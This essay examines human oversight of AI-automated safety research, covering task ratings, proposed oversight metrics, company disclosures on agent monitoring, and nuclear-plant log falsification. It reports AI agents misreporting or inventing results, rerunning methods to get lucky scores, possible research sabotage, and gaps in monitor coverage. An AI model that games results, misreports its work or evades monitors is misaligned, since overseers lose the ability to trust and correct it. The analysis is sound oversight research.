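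The contrast between the experiments fits the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as recognizing a bus in a picture. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Mistakes in safety research may not be corrected in time, because a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before the mistake is found.

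### What the proposals ask of people

The simplest proposal is to require human approval. According to Bodkin and colleagues, scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared in a 2024 statement from Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

The Beijing standard's wording leaves a lot open. In an early study within the same paper, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. People set the goal and the rules, and Sonnet wrote the training data. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This meets the standard if a person only has to approve the project once, but it may not if a person must approve each change to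 the model, because the search depended on trying many changes quickly.

Others have since looked for a minimum standard, as the title of *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests. Lin and colleagues (2026) define theirs by what people understand. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin's group believes oversight becomes empty below a critical level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Lin's group would regularly test what people understand without AI help, and would require the institution to act when understanding falls too low. Bodkin and colleagues object that this does not say how to apply the principle at a leading AI company, and propose their comprehension audits for that purpose.

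Nguyen rejected the paper on the alarm partly because he knew the earlier work that it repeated. A reviewer could understand all of the agent's code and experiments without knowing about that earlier work, so a test of understanding would also have to cover the surrounding field.

Some researchers doubt that any such line would hold. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But Bodkin and colleagues report that the researchers were sceptical about defining red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that matters. In the deception test, it is easy to verify that a named person opened 200 transcripts, but that person could still approve the results with little thought. Requiring them to exercise real judgement is closer to what everyone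 wants, but compliance would be nearly impossible to verify.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates judging research outputs from judging the process that produced them. Both experiments show why the difference matters. When an agent reruns an unchanged method and gets a higher score by luck, the result looks like any other good result, and only the record of earlier attempts reveals the luck. Similarly, the agent's logs show that it stopped exploring after five hours, but someone who read only the finished paper on personality traits might not guess this.

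Judging the process takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues found the agents' records too long for a model to read at once, so they had AI monitors work through them in pieces. Checking the output usually takes less work, and if there is a trustworthy answer to compare it with, a person may not need to know how the AI got there. Where there is no such answer, as with the conclusion of a research paper, a reviewer who ignores the process has little to judge by except how convincing the text is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI may become good at being convincing. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people do not notice.

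### The case for replacing human reviewers

The opposing view is that people are slow, expensive and unreliable reviewers, and that AI is already better or soon will be. There is considerable evidence against human reviewers. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A rule that requires human approval might therefore make decisions on borderline work little better than random.

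Lower cost is another reason to automate evaluation tasks. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. Chan and colleagues add that automated oversight tools could eventually do the job better and more cheaply than people, and that a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. Anthropic's estimate that its automated code reviewer would have caught bugs its engineers missed also supports automation.

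This makes a strong case for adding AI reviewers but a weaker one for removing people, because the value of a second reviewer depends on which faults each reviewer misses as well as how many. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 faults in 100 and a person misses 30. If their misses are independent, the person catches 7 of the 10 faults the AI missed, despite missing three times as many overall, and only 3 in 100 get past both. A second AI reviewer that misses exactly the same faults as the first catches none of those 10. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes.

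If a person only reads the AI's verdict and agrees with it, they will miss whatever the AI missed, and by the same arithmetic 10 faults in 100 will still get through. To keep the benefit of human review, the person has to form a view of at least some of the work before seeing the AI's verdict.

Which tasks should stay with people depends mainly on whether anyone can measure the AI reviewer's accuracy. If the AI does better than a company's staff on a large set of cases with known answers, requiring people to do the routine work is hard to justify. The NeurIPS figures do not settle whether AI is more accurate, because they show only that people disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues could not settle it either, because they had no good agent-written paper on which to test the AI reviewers.

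### Six tasks, rated

The deception test involves six tasks, from design to release. The table rates each task on whether there is a right answer to check against, whether an error would be discovered later, and whether an AI judge would share the flaws of the AI that did the work. No source directly gives the ratings marked "inferred". The ratings credited to Bowkis and colleagues are based on their arguments, not measurements.

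| Task | Is there a right answer to check against? | Would an error surface later? | Would an AI judge share the author's flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the failure and how to measure it | No, on the argument of Bowkis and colleagues | Only if someone tries other measures, as Chen and colleagues did | Probably, because it applies the definition it is given (inferred) |
| Writing the scenarios and the code | In part: Chen and colleagues checked answer keys by hand | A crash would; a test that the model recognizes might not (inferred) | Probably, if both come from the same model family (inferred) |
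| Running the experiments | Mostly yes (inferred) | Usually, when someone repeats the run (inferred) | Not always: a supervising agent caught five false reports in the runs of Kirgis and colleagues |
| Grading the transcripts | In part: people can label a sample (inferred) | Perhaps, once the model is in use (inferred) | Probably, if both come from the same model family (inferred) |
| Drawing a conclusion from the results | No, on the argument of Bowkis and colleagues | Slowly, through later research, on the same argument | In part: AI reviewers saw flaws but misjudged their weight, as Kirgis and colleagues found |
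| Approving the release | Not before release, on the argument of Bowkis and colleagues | Yes, but perhaps too late, on the same argument | Probably, because the judge and the evidence may share training (inferred) |

Running the experiments is the easiest task to hand over to AI agents. The agents in both studies did it well, and other agents caught some of their mistakes. In the runs Kirgis and colleagues studied, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, found the problem each time.

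An AI can also grade most of the transcripts, provided that people grade a random sample without seeing its grades. The company can then compare the two sets of grades to estimate the AI's accuracy, an estimate that the case for replacing people lacks. If the AI and the people disagree on 5 of 200 transcripts, the company can review those five to find out which grades were right. But a random sample of that size would still miss most rare failures.

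People and AI should share the writing of scenarios and code. An AI can produce them faster, but it can also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A person should at least read a few dozen examples, together with the model's answers, before anyone relies on the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with their benchmarks.

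People should keep the three remaining tasks: defining the failure, drawing the conclusion and approving the release. A mistake in any of these can spoil everything that follows, there is no answer key to show that an AI does better, and an AI judge may repeat the mistakes of the AI whose work it is judging. People are not reliably good at these tasks either, and Bowkis and colleagues count judgements of this kind among those that people get systematically wrong. People can still use AI critics. The AI reviewer of the alarm paper raised the right objection, but its review still needed a reader who could see that this objection mattered more than the others.

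Approving a release poses a separate difficulty because it requires combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose a company has ten studies that suggest its model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI-written evidence will contain many such links, because the agents that produce it share their weights, data and training, and that some of the links will be unknown. The person who signs should therefore have to write down which assumptions the studies share and what would follow if each were false. A permission list could reserve the signature for a named person, and an auditor could then question that person about the written answer.

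## Measures for tracking human oversight, and what companies publish

A company could reserve all three of those tasks for people and still review work less thoroughly each month as AI produces more. Only someone who measures the reviews regularly would notice. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that companies could use to track how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast AI is improving and what happens to oversight. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own research, with far more detail on how much work AI does than on how well people check it.

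### The 14 measures

Five of the measures come from experiments. A company can test AI systems on research tasks and compare AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. It can tell an AI to sabotage research and count how often the company's safeguards catch the attempt. It can also test models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, and calculate how much less computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance than a year earlier.

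Two more measures come from surveys, in which staff report how much AI speeds up their work and what role it plays in high-stakes decisions. Three come from records of daily work: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work turns out to be defective with and without human review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four describe the organization: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power between activities, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and the permission list.

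The staged sabotage resembles planted test items, since the company knows what should be found. But Chan and colleagues count it only as a measure of oversight capacity, because it takes place in a controlled setting. A company whose safeguards do well in the experiment may not apply them to its real work.

Five of the 14 measures directly concern human checks. A permission list shows which rules exist. The survey on decisions and the time records give some evidence that a check took place, and the defect rates and subversion counts give some evidence of what the checks caught or missed. None of the 14 directly tests whether a reviewer understood the work. Chan and colleagues think companies could most easily start with permission lists, the decision survey and time records. Tracking subversion takes more effort, and defect rates take the most.

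### Rules on paper and decisions in practice

A permission list might cover actions such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. For each action, the company records the default level of approval and any notable exceptions. A company that uses agents has already made these choices, so it mostly needs to collect them from its teams and keep the list up to date.

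If AI can take more actions without approval than it could a year ago, it is probably doing more of the research, and the need for oversight has probably grown. The change may still be reasonable if the AI is much more reliable than people at those actions, but the list does not record reliability.

Chan and colleagues warn that a company can keep a strict list but grant exceptions freely or accept perfunctory approvals. A company can also define terms narrowly. If "deploying a model" means releasing it to the public, a rule that requires approval for deployment does not cover use inside the company. Chan and colleagues rate the lists as moderately to highly sensitive, because a detailed one could reveal weaknesses in a company's security. A summary stating only whether AI can change production code without approval would reveal less.

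The decision survey covers how AI is used in decisions in practice. People who approve a training run, a release or a division of computing power between teams would fill in a short form at the time. They would mark whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They would then rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it.

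For the deception test, the form might show that AI graded the transcripts, calculated the deception rate and drafted the memo recommending release. An auditor could compare this with the permission list. If the list reserves the release decision for a person, and the form shows that the person adopted an AI's recommendation unchanged, the auditor knows to ask about that decision.

More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions means more need for oversight, because an error would have larger consequences. A drop in reported involvement is harder to interpret, because people may be relying on AI less or may be less willing to admit it, since researchers could worry about their reputations. A company can also make the results look better by counting few decisions as high-stakes. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk,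 partly because of its sample size and framing.

Chan and colleagues rate the decision survey as highly sensitive because the answers would reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. The survey also does not record whether the decisions were good.

### Where researchers' time goes

To record how researchers spend their time, software on their computers would sort their activity into categories, perhaps using an AI that classifies what is on the screen. The categories would cover the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and work with AI, such as giving it instructions, debugging it and reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category and track them over the months.

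When the share of time spent on reviewing rises, people are probably doing more oversight. But the share can stay the same while each piece of work gets less review. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a week reviewing 40 pieces of AI-generated work, or six minutes on each. If the agents then produce 120 pieces and she still spends four hours, each gets two minutes, but her time record is unchanged. An outsider would therefore need to know the number of outputs as well as the hours.

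Whether a company reports the mean or the median also matters. If one person on a team of ten reviews full-time and nobody else reviews, the mean share of time spent on review is 10% and the median is zero. If the company publishes only the mean, readers can't tell that one person does all the checking.

The software can record that a file was on the screen but not whether anyone was paying attention to it, so a company could count every minute that an AI's output is visible as review, even when the researcher is on the phone. The records also leave out time people spend thinking about a problem away from their desks. Chan and colleagues rate the competitive sensitivity as low to moderate, depending on how detailed the categories are. The greater obstacle may be that researchers object to having their screens monitored all day.

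### Defects with and without review

Of the five, the count of defects comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each output, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, their severity, and whether they were found during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. If the level of review stays the same and defects become more frequent, the work needs more oversight than before.

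Comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed work are easy to misread. In an invented example, a company tracks 200 outputs from its work on the deception test. Of these, 100 are hard, such as an analysis of whether the model recognized the test, and 50 of them contain a fault. The other 100 are routine, such as a script that draws a chart, and 10 of them contain a fault. The manager sensibly sends most of the hard outputs to reviewers, who catch half of the faults in the work they see.

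| | Reviewed by a person | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard outputs | 80 outputs, 40 faulty; 20 faults escape (25%) | 20 outputs, 10 faulty; 10 faults escape (50%) |
| Routine outputs | 20 outputs, 2 faulty; 1 fault escapes (5%) | 80 outputs, 8 faulty; 8 faults escape (10%) |
| All outputs | 100 outputs, 42 faulty; 21 faults escape (21%) | 100 outputs, 18 faulty; 18 faults escape (18%) |

Review halved the rate at which faults escaped, for hard and routine outputs alike. Yet faults escaped in 21% of the reviewed outputs overall, compared with 18% of the others. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs only because the reviewed group contains four times as many hard outputs. If people had reviewed all 200 outputs to the same standard, 30 faults would have escaped (15%), compared with 60 (30%) if they had reviewed none.

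The time to discovery can mislead in the same way. Suppose reviewers find faults on the first day. Routine faults that escape review surface after 10 days, because a chart looks wrong, and hard ones surface after 40. The average time to discovery is then 20 days in the reviewed group and 27 in the other group, so review seems to speed up discovery. But if the company counts only the faults that escaped review, the averages are 39 days and 27, and review seems to delay discovery. If the company stops counting after 30 days, it will have found one escaped fault in the reviewed group and eight in the other, because none of the hard ones will have surfaced yet.

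A company could report true figures selectively, publishing the totals to justify cutting back on review or stopping the count at 30 days to make its reviewers look good. To prevent this, it could set the closing date in advance, publish separate rates for hard and routine work, and have someone sort the outputs by difficulty before anyone knows which are faulty.

Real data would be messier. A bug in code is fairly easy to define, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and the defect may be found only years later. People and AI produce many outputs together, so the company needs a way to label who produced which parts. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes. One company may count a quick glance as a review, while another counts only a detailed audit. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of the data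 as moderate to high because a bad result would expose poor oversight.

### Attempts to subvert the research

The last of the five measures is a count of incidents in which AI systems try to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, putting a backdoor into code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, when and on what task, how the company found out, and how much damage the system did or could have done. It would also assess whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had merely misunderstood its instructions.

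That assessment leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Chen and colleagues counted it as cheating when agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, but a company could record the same behaviour as sloppy statistics and report no incident.

A rise in incidents, even ones the company stopped in time, means that the research needs more oversight, unless the company has become better at finding them. A fall could mean that its AI behaves better, that staff search less, or that the AI has become better at hiding what it does. Suppose a company reads a random 10% of its transcripts one year and finds 40 incidents, then reads a random 2% the next year and finds 20. The count has halved, but the estimated total has risen from 400 to 1,000. An incident count is therefore of little use without a figure for how much the company searched. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as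 moderately to highly sensitive, because publishing it might reduce public confidence in the company's products and help attackers learn about the company's weak points.

### Limits of the framework, and reporting in confidence

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened, so there may be little time left to act by the time the figures look worrying. The measures can also understate a change. If only one task is left to people, such as setting the direction of research, automating it could greatly speed up AI progress but barely change the figures.

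Companies would collect most of the data themselves and could define the categories differently, so outsiders would have trouble checking or comparing the results. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organizations verify the figures, as some already do for AI capability tests, or that companies hire outsiders to collect the data by a standard method.

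They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly with the data reported as industry-wide totals. They name four promising candidates: the decision survey, subversion incidents, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They do not include researchers' time, defect rates or permission lists.

Confidential reports would make it safer for companies to share data that their competitors could use. They would do less to ease companies' fear of intervention, since the government would read them. Industry totals would also hide whether a particular company carries out its checks. If four companies of equal size review every high-stakes decision and a fifth reviews none, the industry average is 80%, but the average doesn't show which company failed to review its decisions. A government would need each company's figures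 to act on them, even if it published only the total.

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these releases as "patchy" and voluntary and calls for more systematic collection.

### What OpenAI reports

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

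The intervention rate is the closest OpenAI comes to a figure for oversight, but it mainly measures how much help the agents need. It counts supplying a missing password as well as correcting a dangerous mistake, and it leaves out careful reviews that find nothing to change. A fall in the rate could mean either that agents have improved or that researchers have stopped checking their work. The rate also covers only tasks that succeeded.

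OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This may be unavoidable at such a scale, but the excluded tasks are probably the ones whose results are hard to judge, so they may be the ones that most need human judgement. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary and says its metrics for success are complex to develop and validate.

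OpenAI gives a clearer picture of how much work there is to oversee. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, total agent time was below human time. As a hypothetical example, if checking a day of agent work took one hour, a researcher would spend 3.1 hours of each eight-hour day on checking. If it took a little over two and a half hours, checking would fill the whole day. Actual review times may differ because an agent's day may contain much or little worth reading. OpenAI does not publish how much time its researchers spend on review.

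OpenAI states that people still make high-stakes decisions: they set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It supports this with a breakdown of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) that its coding agents write. Only a minimal fraction of these tokens go to high-level planning.

However, token counts are a poor measure of influence. An agent may write 100,000 tokens of code for an experiment and then a 50-token recommendation to make the next model larger. The recommendation would be a tiny share of the breakdown, even if a manager adopted it unchanged. The survey that Chan and colleagues propose would record it, because the manager would have to tick the box.

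### The 26% that Claude "leads"

Both companies draw on the same list of tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that economists use to study the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. It also proposed a scale for how far AI has automated each task:

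| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Does the task |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
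| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

OpenAI used the categories to sort its agents' output by type of work, and Anthropic used the scale to rate how much of its work AI does. Their results therefore can't be compared, even though the categories and the scale come from the same source.

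Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September. The 26% for August was up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Because the rise took only six months, a company that reported such a figure once a year could leave outsiders with a badly outdated picture.

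Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that overrates its own family's contribution would raise the figure, and one that counts a supervisor's brief "looks good" as real supervision could lower it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People could check a random sample of the ratings, as they could with graded transcripts, but some disagreement would remain, since ratings on Epoch AI's scale are, by its own account, quite subjective.

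The definition of "leads" causes a problem that better raters might not solve, because levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in what the person does. If Claude completes a task and a supervisor signs off without reading it, the person has contributed almost nothing, and the task belongs at level 5. But the records would show an approval, so a rater would probably put it at level 4. Perfunctory approval can therefore make research look less autonomous than it is. Anthropic's statement that Claude is not fully autonomous in any measured area is only as strong as the evidence that supervisors review Claude's work.

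### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

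A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. One person could read these in a working week at ten a day, so the reviews may well be thorough, but they cover only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures describe the same system over the same period, it processes between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million through this route.

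Researchers also see their agents' work as they use it, so reviewing these 50 cases is only part of the human oversight at Anthropic. Nobody could read all 50 million transcripts, so an outsider would need evidence that the automated stages escalate the right cases. Anthropic could have people review a random sample of the transcripts that the system did not escalate, then publish how many the reviewers would have wanted to see.

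Blocked actions are the closest thing in either company's report to a count of subversion incidents, but they can include mistakes, such as an agent trying to delete the wrong folder, as well as deliberate attempts to disable a safeguard. The rate of blocked actions also depends on how many harmless decisions the agents make. If they took ten times as many trivial steps, the rate would fall to about one in 470,000 even if the number of sabotage attempts stayed the same.

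### What the companies leave out

Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes Anthropic's post in similar detail to Mint and Business Today. None of the three mentions a figure for researchers' time or for defects that escaped review. Compared with the five measures, the September reports look like this:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A general statement that people decide, and planning's share of agents' output | A rating for research as a whole; the press accounts mention no survey of decisions |
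| Researchers' time | Agent time compared with human time, but no time spent on review | The press accounts mention none |
| Defects by level of review | Success and intervention rates, but no defect rates | The press accounts mention none |
| Subversion incidents | Describes incidents, but gives no count | Blocked actions, flagged transcripts and cases sent to people |
| Permission lists | Names some decisions that people keep | Describes a monitor that checks all actions; the press accounts mention no list |

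Two of Anthropic's earlier figures also relate to human oversight. Its estimate of the bugs that an automated reviewer would have caught counts defects that people missed, but only for serious failures that were already known. Its figure for the time agents spend waiting for people doesn't show what those people were doing in the meantime.

Secrecy explains only some of the omissions. Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power as highly sensitive, yet both companies published parts of it. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, and about 12% in the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic cautioned, as Raj notes, that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time but few chips.

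OpenAI gave still more detail about August, when it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

Both companies published mostly percentages rather than absolute amounts, which reveals less to competitors. They could also publish the percentage of time researchers spend on review, which Chan and colleagues rate as less sensitive than computing power. The effort required is a better excuse for not publishing defect rates, since a company would first have to build a system that tracks each output from review to use. A permission list needs no such system, and a short summary of the list would reveal little.

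Google, Meta and xAI publish less information comparable to these reports. Google's figure for AI-generated code measures how much code AI writes, but not how closely engineers read it. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a capability threshold for AI research and recommends high security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. xAI also has a safety framework. Such frameworks state policy, so they can provide at most part of what a permission list would. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

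Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and has urged other developers to publish similar ones. OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. If such a law covered only how much work AI does, companies could comply without disclosing anything about human review.

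Outsiders also cannot independently check the September figures. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor key metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could compare the published figures with the underlying logs, but would still have to verify that the logs were accurate.

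## How falsified inspection logs were detected at nuclear plants

An evaluator who doubts a company's logs of human review has to find out whether people signed for checks they never made. In 1992, supervisors at several American nuclear plants discovered that staff had done this, logging inspections of rooms they had not entered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, documented how the false entries were found and why staff had made them.

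### The rounds at Seabrook

At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, auxiliary operators walked through the site every four hours looking for obvious trouble, such as a stopped motor, a leaking pipe or a meter outside its normal range. An NRC inspection report (1992) describes five such rounds, each with a log sheet of about 40 to 50 items. Most items were of only minor importance to safety, and the sheets gave little guidance on what to look for. On the roving round, which was mostly outdoors, operators usually left the bulky sheets behind, inspected from memory and filled in the sheets back in the control room.

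After two technicians falsified required tests, the company made supervisors check a sample of their staff's work every quarter and let each manager choose a method. On 1 March 1992, one shift superintendent decided to compare an operator's log sheet with a printout from the security department. Operators opened the doors on their rounds with personal card keys, and a computer recorded who went through each door and when. The operator had marked some areas satisfactory although the computer had no record of him entering them. The superintendent questioned him and confirmed that he had not been there.

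A false "satisfactory" looks the same as a true one, so reading the log sheets more carefully would not have helped. There were also at least 14,000 entries from the roughly 360 roving rounds due in January and February alone. According to New Hampshire Yankee's *Operations Department Assessment* (1992), the company's review team therefore extended the superintendent's method. The team picked a few buildings that operators had to enter through card-key doors, compared the door records with the logs, and worked back in stages to March 1990, when the plant received its full-power licence.

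By 5 March the team had identified 23 people who had missed at least one area in those two months. Seven people were responsible for most of the missed inspections. The team also found six occasions since August 1990 when operators had missed a check required by the plant's technical specifications, the binding conditions for running the reactor. One condition required an inspection of a water tank's enclosure every 12 hours. The log called for a visit every four hours, so an operator had to miss three in a row to break the condition. One operator missed three in a row on a weekend shift in November 1991.

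That margin may have made a skipped visit seem harmless. Operators told the review team that they considered rounds less important than procedures, and some said they would never intentionally violate a procedure. The team, made up of the company's own managers and engineers, concluded that the plant had been safe throughout and that most auxiliary operators had no identified performance problem. Seabrook had 31 auxiliary operators, and 23 people had missed an area in two months, so the second conclusion is hard to explain unless the team excused many of the single misses.

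The company suspended five operators for two weeks without pay and forced another to resign. Two licensed reactor operators who had been doing rounds lost their licences. Superintendents now had to compare the logs with the door records on every shift.

### Why staff signed for checks they had not made

The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) warned all nuclear operators about Seabrook and reported similar false entries at two other plants, Millstone and Oyster Creek. Random checks at a fourth plant, Haddam Neck, had found no discrepancies. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two technicians had failed to follow the procedure for testing part of the reactor's shutdown system and had then made up the data. Door records are little use for detecting that kind of falsification, because a technician can be at the instrument and still invent a reading.

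NRC inspectors then looked into the problem nationwide. According to the NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), about 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs. The NRC cautions against comparing plants because some had more computerized doors and some checked far more logs. A plant with few such doors would show few mismatches even if its staff rarely inspected anything.

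Dishonesty was only one cause of the falsified logs. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. When a shift included more than one round, operators at several plants did the first rigorously and the second much less formally. At one plant, operators could not reasonably finish their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to put on and take off protective clothing whenever they entered or left a radiation area.

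An AI company can set its reviewers an equally impossible task. If the deception test requires reading 2,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, the work takes 333 hours, but five reviewers have only 200 hours in a working week. A manager who insists on all 2,000 by Friday will get skimmed transcripts or false entries. An auditor could spot the shortfall in the staffing plan before looking at any logs.

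In 1993 the NRC issued violation notices to the companies whose staff had falsified logs. It did not fine them, because they had found the problems themselves or in audits that followed its warning, corrected them and disciplined the people involved. The NRC was harsher with Vogtle after its own inspection uncovered another case there in 2016. *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* reports that at least 13 operators had made entries in an electronic log for areas they had not entered. The NRC (2018) proposed a $145,000 penalty, although it knew of no equipment fault that the operators had missed. Leniency towards companies that find their own false records gives companies a reason to check their logs.

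Someone also has to act on problems found in the records. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, seven contract workers falsified fire inspection records between July 2013 and April 2014. The NRC found that a supervisor had received information about suspected wrongdoing and wilfully failed to act on it.

### Records that the signer cannot change

The superintendent at Seabrook could catch the operator because the operator filled in the log sheet himself but had no control over the door record. It also helped that the security department collected the door data for its own purposes, so operators apparently gave it little thought when they filled in their sheets. The best way to test any claim that a person carried out a check is to compare it with a record that the person making the claim does not control.

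A regulator, however, has to check the company's own claim, and Seabrook's owner controlled both the door records and the logs. An AI company likewise runs the servers that record which transcripts its reviewers open, so staff with enough access could add the missing entries before an auditor arrives.

US drug regulations include rules against this kind of tampering. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), Part 11 of the federal food and drug regulations, covers companies that keep required records electronically. Their systems must limit access to authorized people and be able to detect altered records. They must also keep a secure audit trail that automatically records the time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. Earlier entries must remain readable after a change. Each electronic signature must be accompanied by its meaning, such as review, approval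 or authorship, which would have prevented the confusion among plant operators about what they were signing.

Financial auditors work under a similar rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, requires them to close the file on each audit by a fixed deadline. After that, they can add documents if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they cannot delete any. The board has also penalized firms for backdating sign-offs.

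These rules make it harder for an employee to rewrite a record, but the company still runs the system. To make its own tampering detectable too, an AI company could use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each log entry gets a fingerprint calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

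*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 100, fingerprints 40 to 100 change. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor can see that the log no longer matches. The company could still enter a review that never happened, but only on the same day, before anyone had asked about it.

### A yellow placard on a panel

A trustworthy record of who was present still doesn't show whether that person looked at anything. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2021) describes a test of this at a plant in Louisiana. On 1 September 2019, a shift manager placed a bright yellow placard on an alarm panel that operators had to check on their rounds. An experienced operator and a trainee came through the area, and neither noticed the placard. The operator pointed towards three panels, called out their numbers and kept walking without looking at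 them. The trainee took this to mean the panels were fine and entered them as satisfactory in a handheld device.

A door record would not have exposed the false readings at River Bend, because both men had been in the right place. Better recording equipment didn't expose them either. After the Seabrook case, the company's review team had recommended considering updated tools for recording data on rounds, but the handheld device at River Bend stored readings that nobody had taken. The company temporarily disqualified both men. The NRC later issued a violation for the incomplete rounds. It proposed a $150,000 penalty at the same time, but for the misuse of a key.

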